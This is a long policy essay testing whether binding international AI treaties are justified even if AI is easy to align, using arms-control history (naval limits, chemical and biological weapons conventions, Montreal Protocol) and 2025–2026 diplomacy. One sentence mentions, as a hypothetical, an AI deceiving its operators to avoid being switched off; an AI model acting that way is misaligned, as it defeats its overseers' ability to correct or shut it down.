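# Reasons for binding international AI rules that hold even if AI is easy to align

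## What the claim says and how to test it

States have begun to write international rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Some are voluntary declarations, and a few are treaties that bind the states that join them. A common argument for binding rules starts from the fear that advanced AI will escape its makers' control. Some people who expect engineers to solve that problem in time conclude that binding rules would then have no purpose.

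Suppose a man in one country rents access to a very capable AI system that has no aims of its own and does exactly what he asks. He asks it to help him shut down the water supply of a city in another country. It plans the attack, writes the code and fixes the errors when the first attempt fails. The city's government has no authority over the man, the company that rents him the system, or the country where they are based.

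Nobody in this case has lost control of an AI. Yet the claim under test is that states should accept binding international rules on AI only if advanced AI will be hard to align, that is, hard to make do what its operators intend. Written out as an argument, it runs roughly like this:

1. Binding international rules cost states a good deal, so states should accept them only against a grave danger that crosses borders and that they cannot handle separately.
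2. Loss of control is the only danger of that kind that AI brings.
3. If AI is easy to align, ordinary effort will prevent loss of control.
4. So if AI is easy to align, states should not accept binding rules on AI.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 3 is close to true by definition. Premise 1 is a respectable view about treaties in general. Most of the weight falls on premise 2, and the man with the water supply is a first reason to doubt it. (Arguments about human rights, or about sharing the wealth that AI creates, press on premise 1 instead, because they appeal to duties and bargains as well as to dangers.)

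A fair test of the claim must assume that the alignment optimist, who expects alignment to succeed in time with ordinary effort, is right about all the technical questions. The next step is to look for alignment-independent reasons, meaning reasons for a rule that still hold when every AI system is obedient. One good reason of this kind would refute the claim as stated, though it might support only a narrow rule, far short of the halt on AI development that some pessimists want.

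### Obedient AI and value-aligned AI

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers and operators intend, without hidden or harmful aims of its own. Two kinds of AI fit this definition. Obedient AI reliably does what its operator intends, whatever the operator's aims. Value-aligned AI also holds good values and refuses some orders. An operator who wants help with an attack would get it from an obedient system but not from a value-aligned one.

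So an optimist can reply that really good alignment also prevents misuse. That is true of any one system, but preventing misuse worldwide takes much more than technical success. Every sufficiently capable system within the man's reach would have to hold good values, and that depends on what developers choose to build and sell. A developer who can make both obedient systems and ones with good values may well sell the obedient ones to customers who dislike refusals, and armies will presumably want systems that follow orders. Value alignment everywhere looks more like a policy outcome than an engineering result, and a state that wanted a guarantee of it abroad would probably need an international rule.

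Other reasons depend less on whether aligned AI is obedient or has good values. Two rival governments may each run AI with excellent values and still fear each other if neither can inspect the other's system. It is therefore right to start by assuming obedience, although AI with good values would weaken some of the reasons, especially misuse.

### What makes a rule binding

A binding rule is an obligation under international law, usually in a treaty, whose breach is a legal wrong. Soft law covers the declarations, norms and standards that states endorse without legal obligation. These two terms simplify how agreements differ. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) distinguished three dimensions. Obligation means a commitment legally binds a state, so that others can judge its conduct by the general rules and procedures of international law. Precision means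 the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation means states have given third parties authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each is a matter of degree, and an agreement can be strong on one and weak on another.

The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water shows that a treaty can be binding and quite precise while delegating almost no authority to anyone.

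A decision of the UN Security Council can bind even states that had no vote on it. In *Resolution 1540* (2004), the Council, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, decided that all states shall adopt and enforce laws against non-state actors making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) pointed out that the resolution bound every UN member and came about faster than treaties usually do. The resolution is less precise than the test ban, since it requires "appropriate effective" laws and leaves each state to work out what those are. It also delegated little, setting up a committee for two years at most to report to the Council on how states were carrying it out.

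The standard example of soft law is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe. It was moderately precise, and its text stated explicitly that it created no legal obligation. Abbott and colleagues stress that such a declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty, so whether an agreement is binding is separate from how ambitious it is.

A binding treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation of European states, describes its Framework Convention on AI as the first legally binding treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It counted 21 signatories in June 2026. Signing a treaty usually only announces an intention, and a state or body consents to the obligations when it ratifies. The Council reported that the European Union ratified the convention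 in May 2026.

No world police force enforces these instruments, so making them binding has more modest effects. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) collects the usual account of them. Legal commitments are more credible because a state that breaks them risks heavier sanctions or more damage to its reputation. They often require domestic legislation, which people inside the country can use against their own government. They can also set up bodies that monitor compliance and interpret vague clauses.

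Binding agreements take long, hard bargaining, limit states' freedom in sensitive areas, and are difficult to change. Soft law is easier to agree on and more flexible, and states sometimes promise more when they need not worry about enforcement. These are serious advantages for a technology that changes as fast as AI, and anyone arguing for a treaty has to show that its benefits outweigh them.

### Four questions for every reason

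A reason for a binding rule counts against the claim if it gets a yes to each of these:

1. Does the problem persist when every AI system is obedient?
2. Does it cross borders, so that one state's conduct harms people in another?
3. Would voluntary promises fail to solve it?
4. Would a rule whose observance others can check do more good than harm?

The persistence requirement excludes the pessimist's reasons, which depend on AI being hard to align. An AI that deceives its operators so that they will not switch it off may be the worst danger of all, but the claim assumes that no such AI exists. The requirement about borders excludes any problem that a country can settle with its own laws.

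The question about promises needs care because plenty of international cooperation works without legal force. If companies in many countries want a common format for labelling AI-made images, each gains by using the format the others use, so a published standard is enough. Abbott and colleagues place such coordination standards among the arrangements that work without legal obligation. Promises fail where each party gains by breaking its word while the others keep theirs, or where a single holdout can spoil the result for everybody. Shaffer and Pollack report much the same pattern in practice, with states tending to choose hard law where cooperation brings large gains and cheating is tempting and damaging.

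Showing that states would obey a rule does not show that the rule would have a net benefit. Shaffer and Pollack, drawing on the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, distinguish compliance, which means only that behaviour matches the rule, from effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the behaviour. A treaty that requires only what states were already doing can have perfect compliance and no effect. A rule that nobody can check may do harm, because it restrains only honest states. Net benefit is the hardest of the four questions, and the answer will often depend on the details of verification, meaning how parties check on one another.

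A duty on every state to criminalise using AI to help anyone build a biological weapon passes the test easily. An obedient system would give that help, and epidemics spread across borders. A voluntary pledge would leave out the very states that don't bother to legislate, and a plotter needs only one such state as a base. The duty is a light burden because it forbids nothing that a decent laboratory wants to do, and other governments can at least check whether the law has been passed. Resolution 1540 already comes close to imposing this duty, since it requires states to outlaw assistance to such weapons programmes and makes no exception for any tool. Rules on who may build or sell the most capable systems are a harder case because they require far more of states.

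Students' use of AI to write their homework fails this test as a reason for binding international rules. It passes the first question because the problem would persist with obedient AI, and in fact arises because the AI does what students ask. It fails the second because a school in Portugal loses nothing when a school in Peru tolerates the practice, and each country can change its own examinations.

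### Dangers that need no disobedient machine

Two works from 2019 offer categories for separating such dangers from loss of control. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Loss of control belongs with the accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this sorting left out structure, meaning the way a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, so that even competent and well-meaning people come under pressure to take risks.

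Their example is the European railways of 1914, which worked as intended. On one prominent reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis among largely defensive powers into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

The AI version concerns nuclear deterrence, which rests on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Better collection and processing of data might let one state track the missiles and submarines its rival would need to strike back. Fearing their loss, the rival would then have a motive to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The fighting that followed need not involve any AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible the scenario is. Their account matters for the claim because it explains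 that one country cannot fix such a problem alone, since replacing any single decision maker with a wiser one would leave the level of risk about the same.

The three categories overlap. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The crash is a standard example of an AI accident, but the car did more or less what its engineers had set it up to do, and it is not obvious that better alignment would have prevented the death.

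The labels are troublesome partly because they also suggest whether someone is to blame. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah remarked that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The claim depends instead on whether the machine did what its operators intended, and by that measure some accidents would still happen even if AI were aligned.

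Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is about technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white or grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing even the gravest crimes, no mechanism reliably solves high-stakes problems between states, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade.

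In a case he calls "easy nukes", Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hardly anyone would want to destroy a city, but he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do it and that no threat of punishment would deter them. In a world of billions, that means thousands of people. A weapon that was harder to make would pose a similar danger if each use did more harm. An example is a pathogen that could kill billions but took five semi-skilled people a year to make.

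In a "safe first strike" scenario, the danger comes from states. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect during the Cold War, whichever superpower struck first could have expected to survive, and mutual fear might have started a war that neither wanted. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that could create a situation like this.

In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is so sensitive that ordinary emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. No single emitter can do much damage, but each still gains a little by continuing to emit. Bostrom guesses that saving less than 1 per cent of annual income might tempt half of humanity into an act that is ruinous when that many people do it.

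None of these involves a disobedient machine. Only Bostrom's remaining type, "surprising strangelets", resembles hidden misalignment. In it, a physics experiment destroys the planet because of a risk that everyone would have misjudged, even with perfect coordination. The claim that only pessimism justifies binding rules in effect treats AI as a danger of only this type. Rivalry can affect decisions even here. Bostrom asks what the leaders of the Manhattan Project would have done if their calculations had left a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. They might have gone ahead because they feared that Germany would.

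His remedies differ with the type. A state needs extremely effective policing against "easy nukes", and international governance is also needed because a single state that refuses to police endangers all the others. Domestic policing does little against "safe first strike", since the states themselves have the motive to attack, so they need some way to bind one another. "Worse global warming" requires a means of making every state do its share.

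Bostrom concluded that this is a pro tanto reason (one that other reasons may outweigh) to strengthen surveillance and policing and to create global governance capable of decisive action. The reason is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also argued against waiting for a clear warning, because agreements can take decades and the warning might come days before the harm.

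He hedged the conclusion heavily, offering no judgment on the overall balance and acknowledging that surveillance could entrench despots and that a captured world government might permanently end political progress. He suggested starting with partial measures, such as tracking key biological materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of some laboratory staff and strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was more sceptical. He doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

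Binding international rules can be worth having against harms far smaller than the devastation of civilisation, so a reason for them can pass the four questions even if Bostrom's hypothesis is false. The hypothesis supports having the capacity to stop a catastrophe by any means, which need not include a treaty. Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower strong enough to impose safety on everyone else would suffice. Anyone who wants law between states instead has to explain what is wrong with relying on such a superpower.

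## The case that only pessimism justifies binding rules

A defender of the claim can admit that serious dangers would remain even if AI were obedient, including most of those on Bostrom's list. The defender then needs only a weaker version of the claim's second premise, that loss of control is the only danger from AI that outweighs the drawbacks of a binding international rule. Four arguments support this version. They come from people who disagree about almost everything else, and some would reject the conclusion.

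### Why a rule on obedient AI is harder to keep

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every intellectual task. In a talk on the draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the institute's Aaron Scher (2025) said that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everybody else.

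Scher was comparing AI with earlier arms control, but his remark can also be used to argue against rules on obedient AI. Governments have little reason to break a ban on superintelligence if it would kill whoever built it, since no sane government would want it. But if it would obey its builder, a state that built it in secret while the others kept the ban could gain a huge military and economic lead. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, add that states cheat on legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake. They expect AI safety agreements will never bind illiberal states, and that rivals would use any limits the United States accepted to catch up or pull ahead.

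Suppose a government thinks its AI system would turn out misaligned with probability p, and it values the advantage of an obedient system at G and the loss from a misaligned one at L. If everyone else keeps the ban, the government expects to gain by breaking it when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which is the same as p being less than G/(G + L). When AI is easy to align, p is close to zero, so the government expects to gain. But it can also expect to gain when alignment is hard. If L is nine times G, for example, it expects to gain at any probability below one in ten. A government that gave proper weight to its people's survival would set L at far more than nine times G, but some governments are reckless, and some are hopeful enough to put p near zero whatever the truth is.

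Fear also restrains a government less if it expects a rival to build the system anyway, since it would then face the loss whatever it did. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe AI developers as stuck in this kind of collective action problem. They note that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him. Their proposed treaty therefore relies on inspections and sanctions rather than self-interest.

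The bigger problem with the compliance argument is that a rule can be warranted even if it is hard to keep. The temptation to cheat is a reason to prefer a binding rule to a promise. People can save money by not paying tax, which is why governments make it compulsory. If nobody could gain by building a dangerous system, a convincing scientific report might be enough to stop everyone, and a treaty would add little.

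The temptation to break a rule does count against it when nobody can check compliance. McBride and Thierer argue that inspectors could monitor nuclear weapons because the components were scarce, expensive or bulky. Checking an AI system would probably require deep access to models, data and code, and they think it highly unlikely that anyone would grant such access. In an analysis of AI governance, Chatham House likewise judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (a model's trained parameters) and training processes.

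These are strong objections to rules about what a model contains. Rules about large data centres look easier to check, since Scher estimates that 50,000 AI chips draw about as much power as a fair-sized town. He admits, though, that a ban on AI research looks hard to verify. Governments also have little temptation to break some rules. Few of them gain anything, for example, when a private resident uses AI to make a pathogen. The compliance problem is worst where a rule limits the power of states themselves.

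### Harms that states can correct afterwards

Scher and colleagues also give grounds for an argument from reversibility. They list dangers from AI that remains a tool: economic upheaval from rapid automation, capabilities that tempt states to strike first, large cyberattacks, new biological weapons, and police states that rely on mass surveillance. They think humanity can probably survive these dangers, though any of them might bring an unprecedented catastrophe. Their main reason for wanting a halt is the danger of AI that could permanently disempower humanity, which they consider greater and less reversible.

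A defender of the claim can add that when a mistake is survivable, states can wait to see which harms appear and then legislate with evidence. Rules that diplomats write in advance will often address the wrong harm. On this view, only an irreversible mistake justifies a rule before the first failure.

This is good advice for much of AI policy. If a hiring program discriminates, or a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the company can fix the product and a court can order compensation. But surviving a harm is different from correcting it. Humanity survived the 1918 influenza, but it killed tens of millions of people, and no later policy could undo those deaths. If someone used obedient AI to engineer a pandemic, the survivors could correct the rules but not the harm. If a moderately burdensome rule could have prevented the pandemic, humanity's eventual recovery would not show that the rule was unnecessary.

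Scher and colleagues write that a halt would also be effective against misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability, and that people who are not worried about misalignment may support it for those reasons. So they do not conclude that only pessimism about alignment justifies binding rules either.

Lasting dominance is an even bigger problem for the argument, because somebody must have the power to correct it. Dictatorships have ended when they lost a war, when crowds filled the streets and the army refused to shoot, or when a ruler died and the successors quarrelled. A ruler whose soldiers, police and censors are obedient AI systems needs the cooperation of far fewer people. It is uncertain how long such a regime could last. But success at alignment makes it easier to build, and relying on later correction is a poor plan if the people who would have to act have lost the means to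 do so.

How much states should give up to prevent a harm still depends on whether it can be reversed. The prospect of extinction, unlike a correctable harm, could justify stopping a whole line of research for decades. There is also a political argument for waiting, since Chatham House thinks substantive and durable AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis. But being content to wait for a crisis assumes that the first one will be small.

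### What a restriction gives up

Alignment removes the largest harm that a restriction on AI could prevent and increases the benefits that the restriction gives up. Banning an obedient machine gives up whatever medicines, discoveries and cheaper goods it would have produced, whereas banning a machine that would have killed everyone gives up nothing, because nobody would have lived to enjoy the benefits. Of the four arguments, this one probably eliminates the most rules that would otherwise be worth having.

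American officials rely heavily on this argument. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that three months earlier Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged governments to approach AI through opportunity and not primarily through restriction. McBride and Thierer point to benefits AI has already brought to science, health care and public administration. They also doubted that AI would create new biological or chemical threats, but they were writing in January 2025, when models were far weaker.

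Supporters of a halt concede much of this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. In his talk, Scher compared AI with CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that states agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol. The CFC market was then worth about $10 billion, while the chipmaker Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025. This is a loose comparison between the market for a product and the value of a company's shares, but a gap that wide suggests that states will find AI much harder to restrict.

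However, greater capability raises the harms as well as the benefits. Scher observes that more powerful AI is also more dangerous, whereas nuclear weapons have a clearly dangerous purpose that sets them apart from nuclear energy. An obedient system that gets better at designing drugs will probably get better at designing poisons. The benefits lost to a restriction depend on which uses it forbids. A worldwide ceiling on training compute rules out every use, good or bad, of the systems that developers never train, while a duty to criminalise AI help with biological weapons rules out only that help. Lost benefits are therefore a strong objection to the ceiling but hardly an objection to the criminal law, so the defender would have to show that every useful rule resembles the ceiling.

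McBride and Thierer also want to protect an American lead in AI, which Scher and colleagues agree their proposed halt would give up. Giving it up would be a real loss to the United States, but countries with no lead to lose will weigh a halt differently. In September 2026, twenty states, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI, and the United States did not join them (Hallas 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*).

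### The danger of a global regulator

A body able to stop any country from training a forbidden system would need to know where the world's large computers are and what runs on them, and be able to shut them down. Whoever controlled that body could use those powers for other purposes. Solving alignment would make this worse in one respect, because the regulator could use obedient AI for surveillance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement opens some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course carries more of that risk.

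McBride and Thierer ask who would decide what "safe" and "fair" mean. A limit on what AI systems can do may also limit what people can say and find out. They worry that other countries would press the United States to give up some of its constitutional protection of speech, and they argue that Russia and China have already worked together on more authoritarian norms for the internet. The Trump administration made a similar complaint in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the administration objected to "burdensome regulations", to cultural agendas at odds with American values, and to the growing influence of the Chinese Communist Party.

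A regulator could also do harm by keeping a bad rule in force. A fixed limit on training compute, for example, permits more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues expect this and would let the treaty's parties change the limits. To keep changes quick, they would have only a few parties decide, starting with a council of the United States and China. Mistakes would be hard to correct if nearly two hundred states had to consent to each amendment, but letting two governments rewrite the treaty gives them a great deal of power over everyone else.

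A global regulator could turn oppressive whether or not AI is easy to align. Pessimists accept that risk because extinction would be worse, but optimists have less to fear from AI itself, so they should accept less risk of oppression.

But how much of this danger a rule creates depends mainly on what Abbott and colleagues call delegation, meaning how much authority the rule gives to third parties. The 1963 test ban set up no regulator. A duty on each state to pass its own criminal law leaves enforcement to national police and courts, and a duty to report accidents would give an international office information but no power to issue orders. A world licensing agency for AI would create much more of the danger. Having no rules carries a similar risk, since a state with unrivalled AI could impose its will on other countries.

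### American opposition to global governance of AI

The United States government is the most powerful opponent of binding rules, and its position has changed little in over a year. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A year later he warned the Council that dialogue must not drift towards global governance (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). On 19 November 2026 Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that need careful management (Hürriyet Daily News,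 *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). At the same talks, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

At home, the administration prefers promises from companies. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a joint commitment with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These promises place no duty on foreign developers that have not signed.

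The American government does not count as a supporter of the claim that only pessimism justifies binding rules, because its officials do not say that they would accept such rules if AI proved hard to align. Kratsios gave his 2026 warning at a Council meeting on the safety risks of advanced AI, with loss of human control on the agenda. The officials do not refuse all cooperation, however. The Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents.

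Chatham House explains the refusal more simply: the United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them under its own law, so it has no incentive to let a treaty constrain them. Chatham House concludes that binding coordination looks difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions. That is a good reason to doubt that a broad treaty will come soon, but it doesn't show that people in other countries, who have no vote on American law, can do without one.

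## Earlier treaties on technologies that stayed under human control

States signed binding treaties on battleships and mustard gas shells, although these weapons had no aims of their own and did what their operators intended. If those treaties were worth signing, a technology can deserve legal limits even when nobody fears losing control of it. Anyone who argues that AI needs no binding rules if it is easy to align has to explain why AI should be an exception.

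Governments made these treaties for four main reasons, which often overlapped. They wanted to escape the cost of an arms race, make a crisis less likely to turn into war, outlaw weapons that were cruel or killed bystanders, and protect the shared environment.

### Expensive races and nervous rivals

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships they could hardly afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they joined France and Italy in capping the total tonnage of their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches.

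The treaty had no inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes British Admiralty papers that called inspection unnecessary because news of a battleship under construction would soon reach London from one source or another. The powers spent less on large warships for over a decade, though they kept arming in other ways. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

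Missile defences can make war more likely. A state that strikes first has to stop only the missiles its victim has left, so even a mediocre defence might tempt it to attack. A rival will also build more missiles to get through the defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 therefore limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Each side monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. American satellites spotted a forbidden Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation six years later. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller hostile states.

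Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses the ABM Treaty to show that a government can have several motives for one treaty. Governments negotiate for disarmament, for stability and for advantage over a rival, and the Nixon administration pursued all three at once. A signature alone therefore doesn't show which danger a government feared, or whether it feared one.

### Weapons that states found intolerable

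Poison gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas and germ weapons in war, but states could still make and store them, many reserved the right to use them in retaliation, and the protocol provided for no inspections. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq gassed Iranians in the 1980s, although both had joined the protocol. The main armies in Europe held large stocks of gas during the Second World War but did not use it against each other in battle, probably more because they feared retaliation than because of the law.

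The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further and prohibited states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. Such weapons were indiscriminate, and many officers thought they had little military use. The convention created no inspectorate. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

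Negotiators learned from this when they wrote the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. It prohibits making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and it requires states to declare their stocks and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who also visit ordinary chemical plants. In July 2023 the United States destroyed its last chemical munition, and the OPCW (2023) reported that it had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes its members had declared. By then 193 states had joined, all but four. But states can keep stocks they don't declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the arsenal it declared, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had since used sarin and chlorine.

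In 1995 states agreed on a protocol banning the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Governments objected to the weapons' intended effect, even though the lasers would have worked as designed. The protocol allows range-finders and other lasers that might blind someone by accident, and it has no inspection system. It is unusual because governments acted before any army had used the weapon widely, and no battlefield use has been confirmed since. The protocol belongs to the same convention under which states have since discussed autonomous weapons.

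### Damage to a shared environment

Fallout from nuclear tests turned up in milk and in children's teeth far from any test site. In the Partial Test Ban of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up all tests except underground ones, the only kind they could not reliably detect from a distance. Seismographs could not always tell small underground tests from earthquakes, so the United States had wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union suspected spying and would allow no more than three. The ban greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed the arms race, because the three governments moved their tests underground and carried out a great many more. France and China, which had not signed, continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

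Nobody meant refrigerators and spray cans to cause harm, but the CFCs they released were thinning the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to freeze and then halve their production and consumption of CFCs, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. States report their production and trade every year. Parties also stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later restricted exports to those countries and trade in some finished products. Manufacturers therefore had little to gain by moving to a country that had refused to sign. A fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes.

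Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, states have phased out about 99 per cent of the listed chemicals, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Air measurements can reveal banned emissions without access to factories. In 2018 scientists reported that the air held more of one banned CFC than official figures could explain. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

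### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states so rarely agree to limit arms. When two rivals both arm, they often end up poorer and about as strong relative to each other as before, so both would be better off with a deal that gave each the same political outcome without the expense. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in, and fear of cheating doesn't explain why states so often refuse to do so.

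Their model shows how much watching a deal needs. Suppose a state that arms in secret has a chance λ of acquiring its new weapon within a given period. If it fails, its rival detects the attempt with probability τ. S is the most that the rival can offer it for keeping the deal, and G is what it gains if the weapon works, both compared with what it would get after the deal collapsed. Leaving aside the cost of the attempt and a small discount for delay, the state keeps the deal when:

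[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG

The left side is what the cheat expects to lose, since it loses the reward if the weapon works and becomes known, or if the rival catches the attempt. If G is four times S and λ is one in ten, the rival needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the attempt. If λ doubles to one in five, the rival needs at least a three-in-four chance. So a weapon that a state can acquire quickly requires much closer monitoring.

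Close monitoring can endanger the inspected state, because an inspector who looks for forbidden missiles in a base also learns how to attack the base. If the inspecting state learns enough, it gains more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal, so the other state refuses to allow such close inspection. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection would expose cheating without revealing so much that the inspected state is unsafe. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

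The conferences between the world wars fit the theory well. The powers that limited battleships also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but agreed on none. A government could turn an airliner into a bomber and a factory worker into a soldier, and foreign spies could not easily tell civilian from military versions. Inspection would have worked, since the Allies had already closely supervised Germany's disarmament. Britain refused to be inspected because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it needed to keep that secret. If France had found out, it would have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

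Negotiations over intermediate-range nuclear missiles went better. These missiles sat on mobile launchers that could be hidden from satellites, so the United States at first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials realised they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American plants. In the second round they proposed permanent monitoring of a single missile factory, using a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were hiding incompetence more than military strength. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987 and destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia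 of deploying a forbidden missile.

The evidence for both cases comes from archives and memoirs, and the officials quoted there worry about inspectors as the theory predicts. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety in period and weapon rather than at random, but the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. The trade-off is better at explaining which agreements states reach than why agreements end.

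### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits its parties from using, making, storing or transferring anti-personnel landmines. It had 166 parties when five of them, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland was due to follow within weeks. Poland left on 20 February 2026, and its government plans to make mines for the first time since the Cold War, as Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish reported in *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026).

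Finland left the Mine Ban Treaty even though mines were as indiscriminate as before. A case study by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), found that Finland did so mainly because the war in Ukraine had changed its assessments of how Russia fights. The damage to the treaty is limited so far, since most parties still observe it. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest number since 2020, but ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria.

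Article 20 of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention allows a state to leave six months after giving notice, but a state at war by then must wait until the war ends. Ukraine has instead declared the treaty "suspended", which Canada, the UN and legal experts consider impossible, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Finland was free to leave but still has to buy its mines. It wants a million of them, with production beginning in 2028, according to Zaghloul's *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (2026), so its neighbours get about two years' warning. A state that left an AI treaty with its chips and models ready might give its neighbours only the notice period as warning, which is an argument for making that period long.

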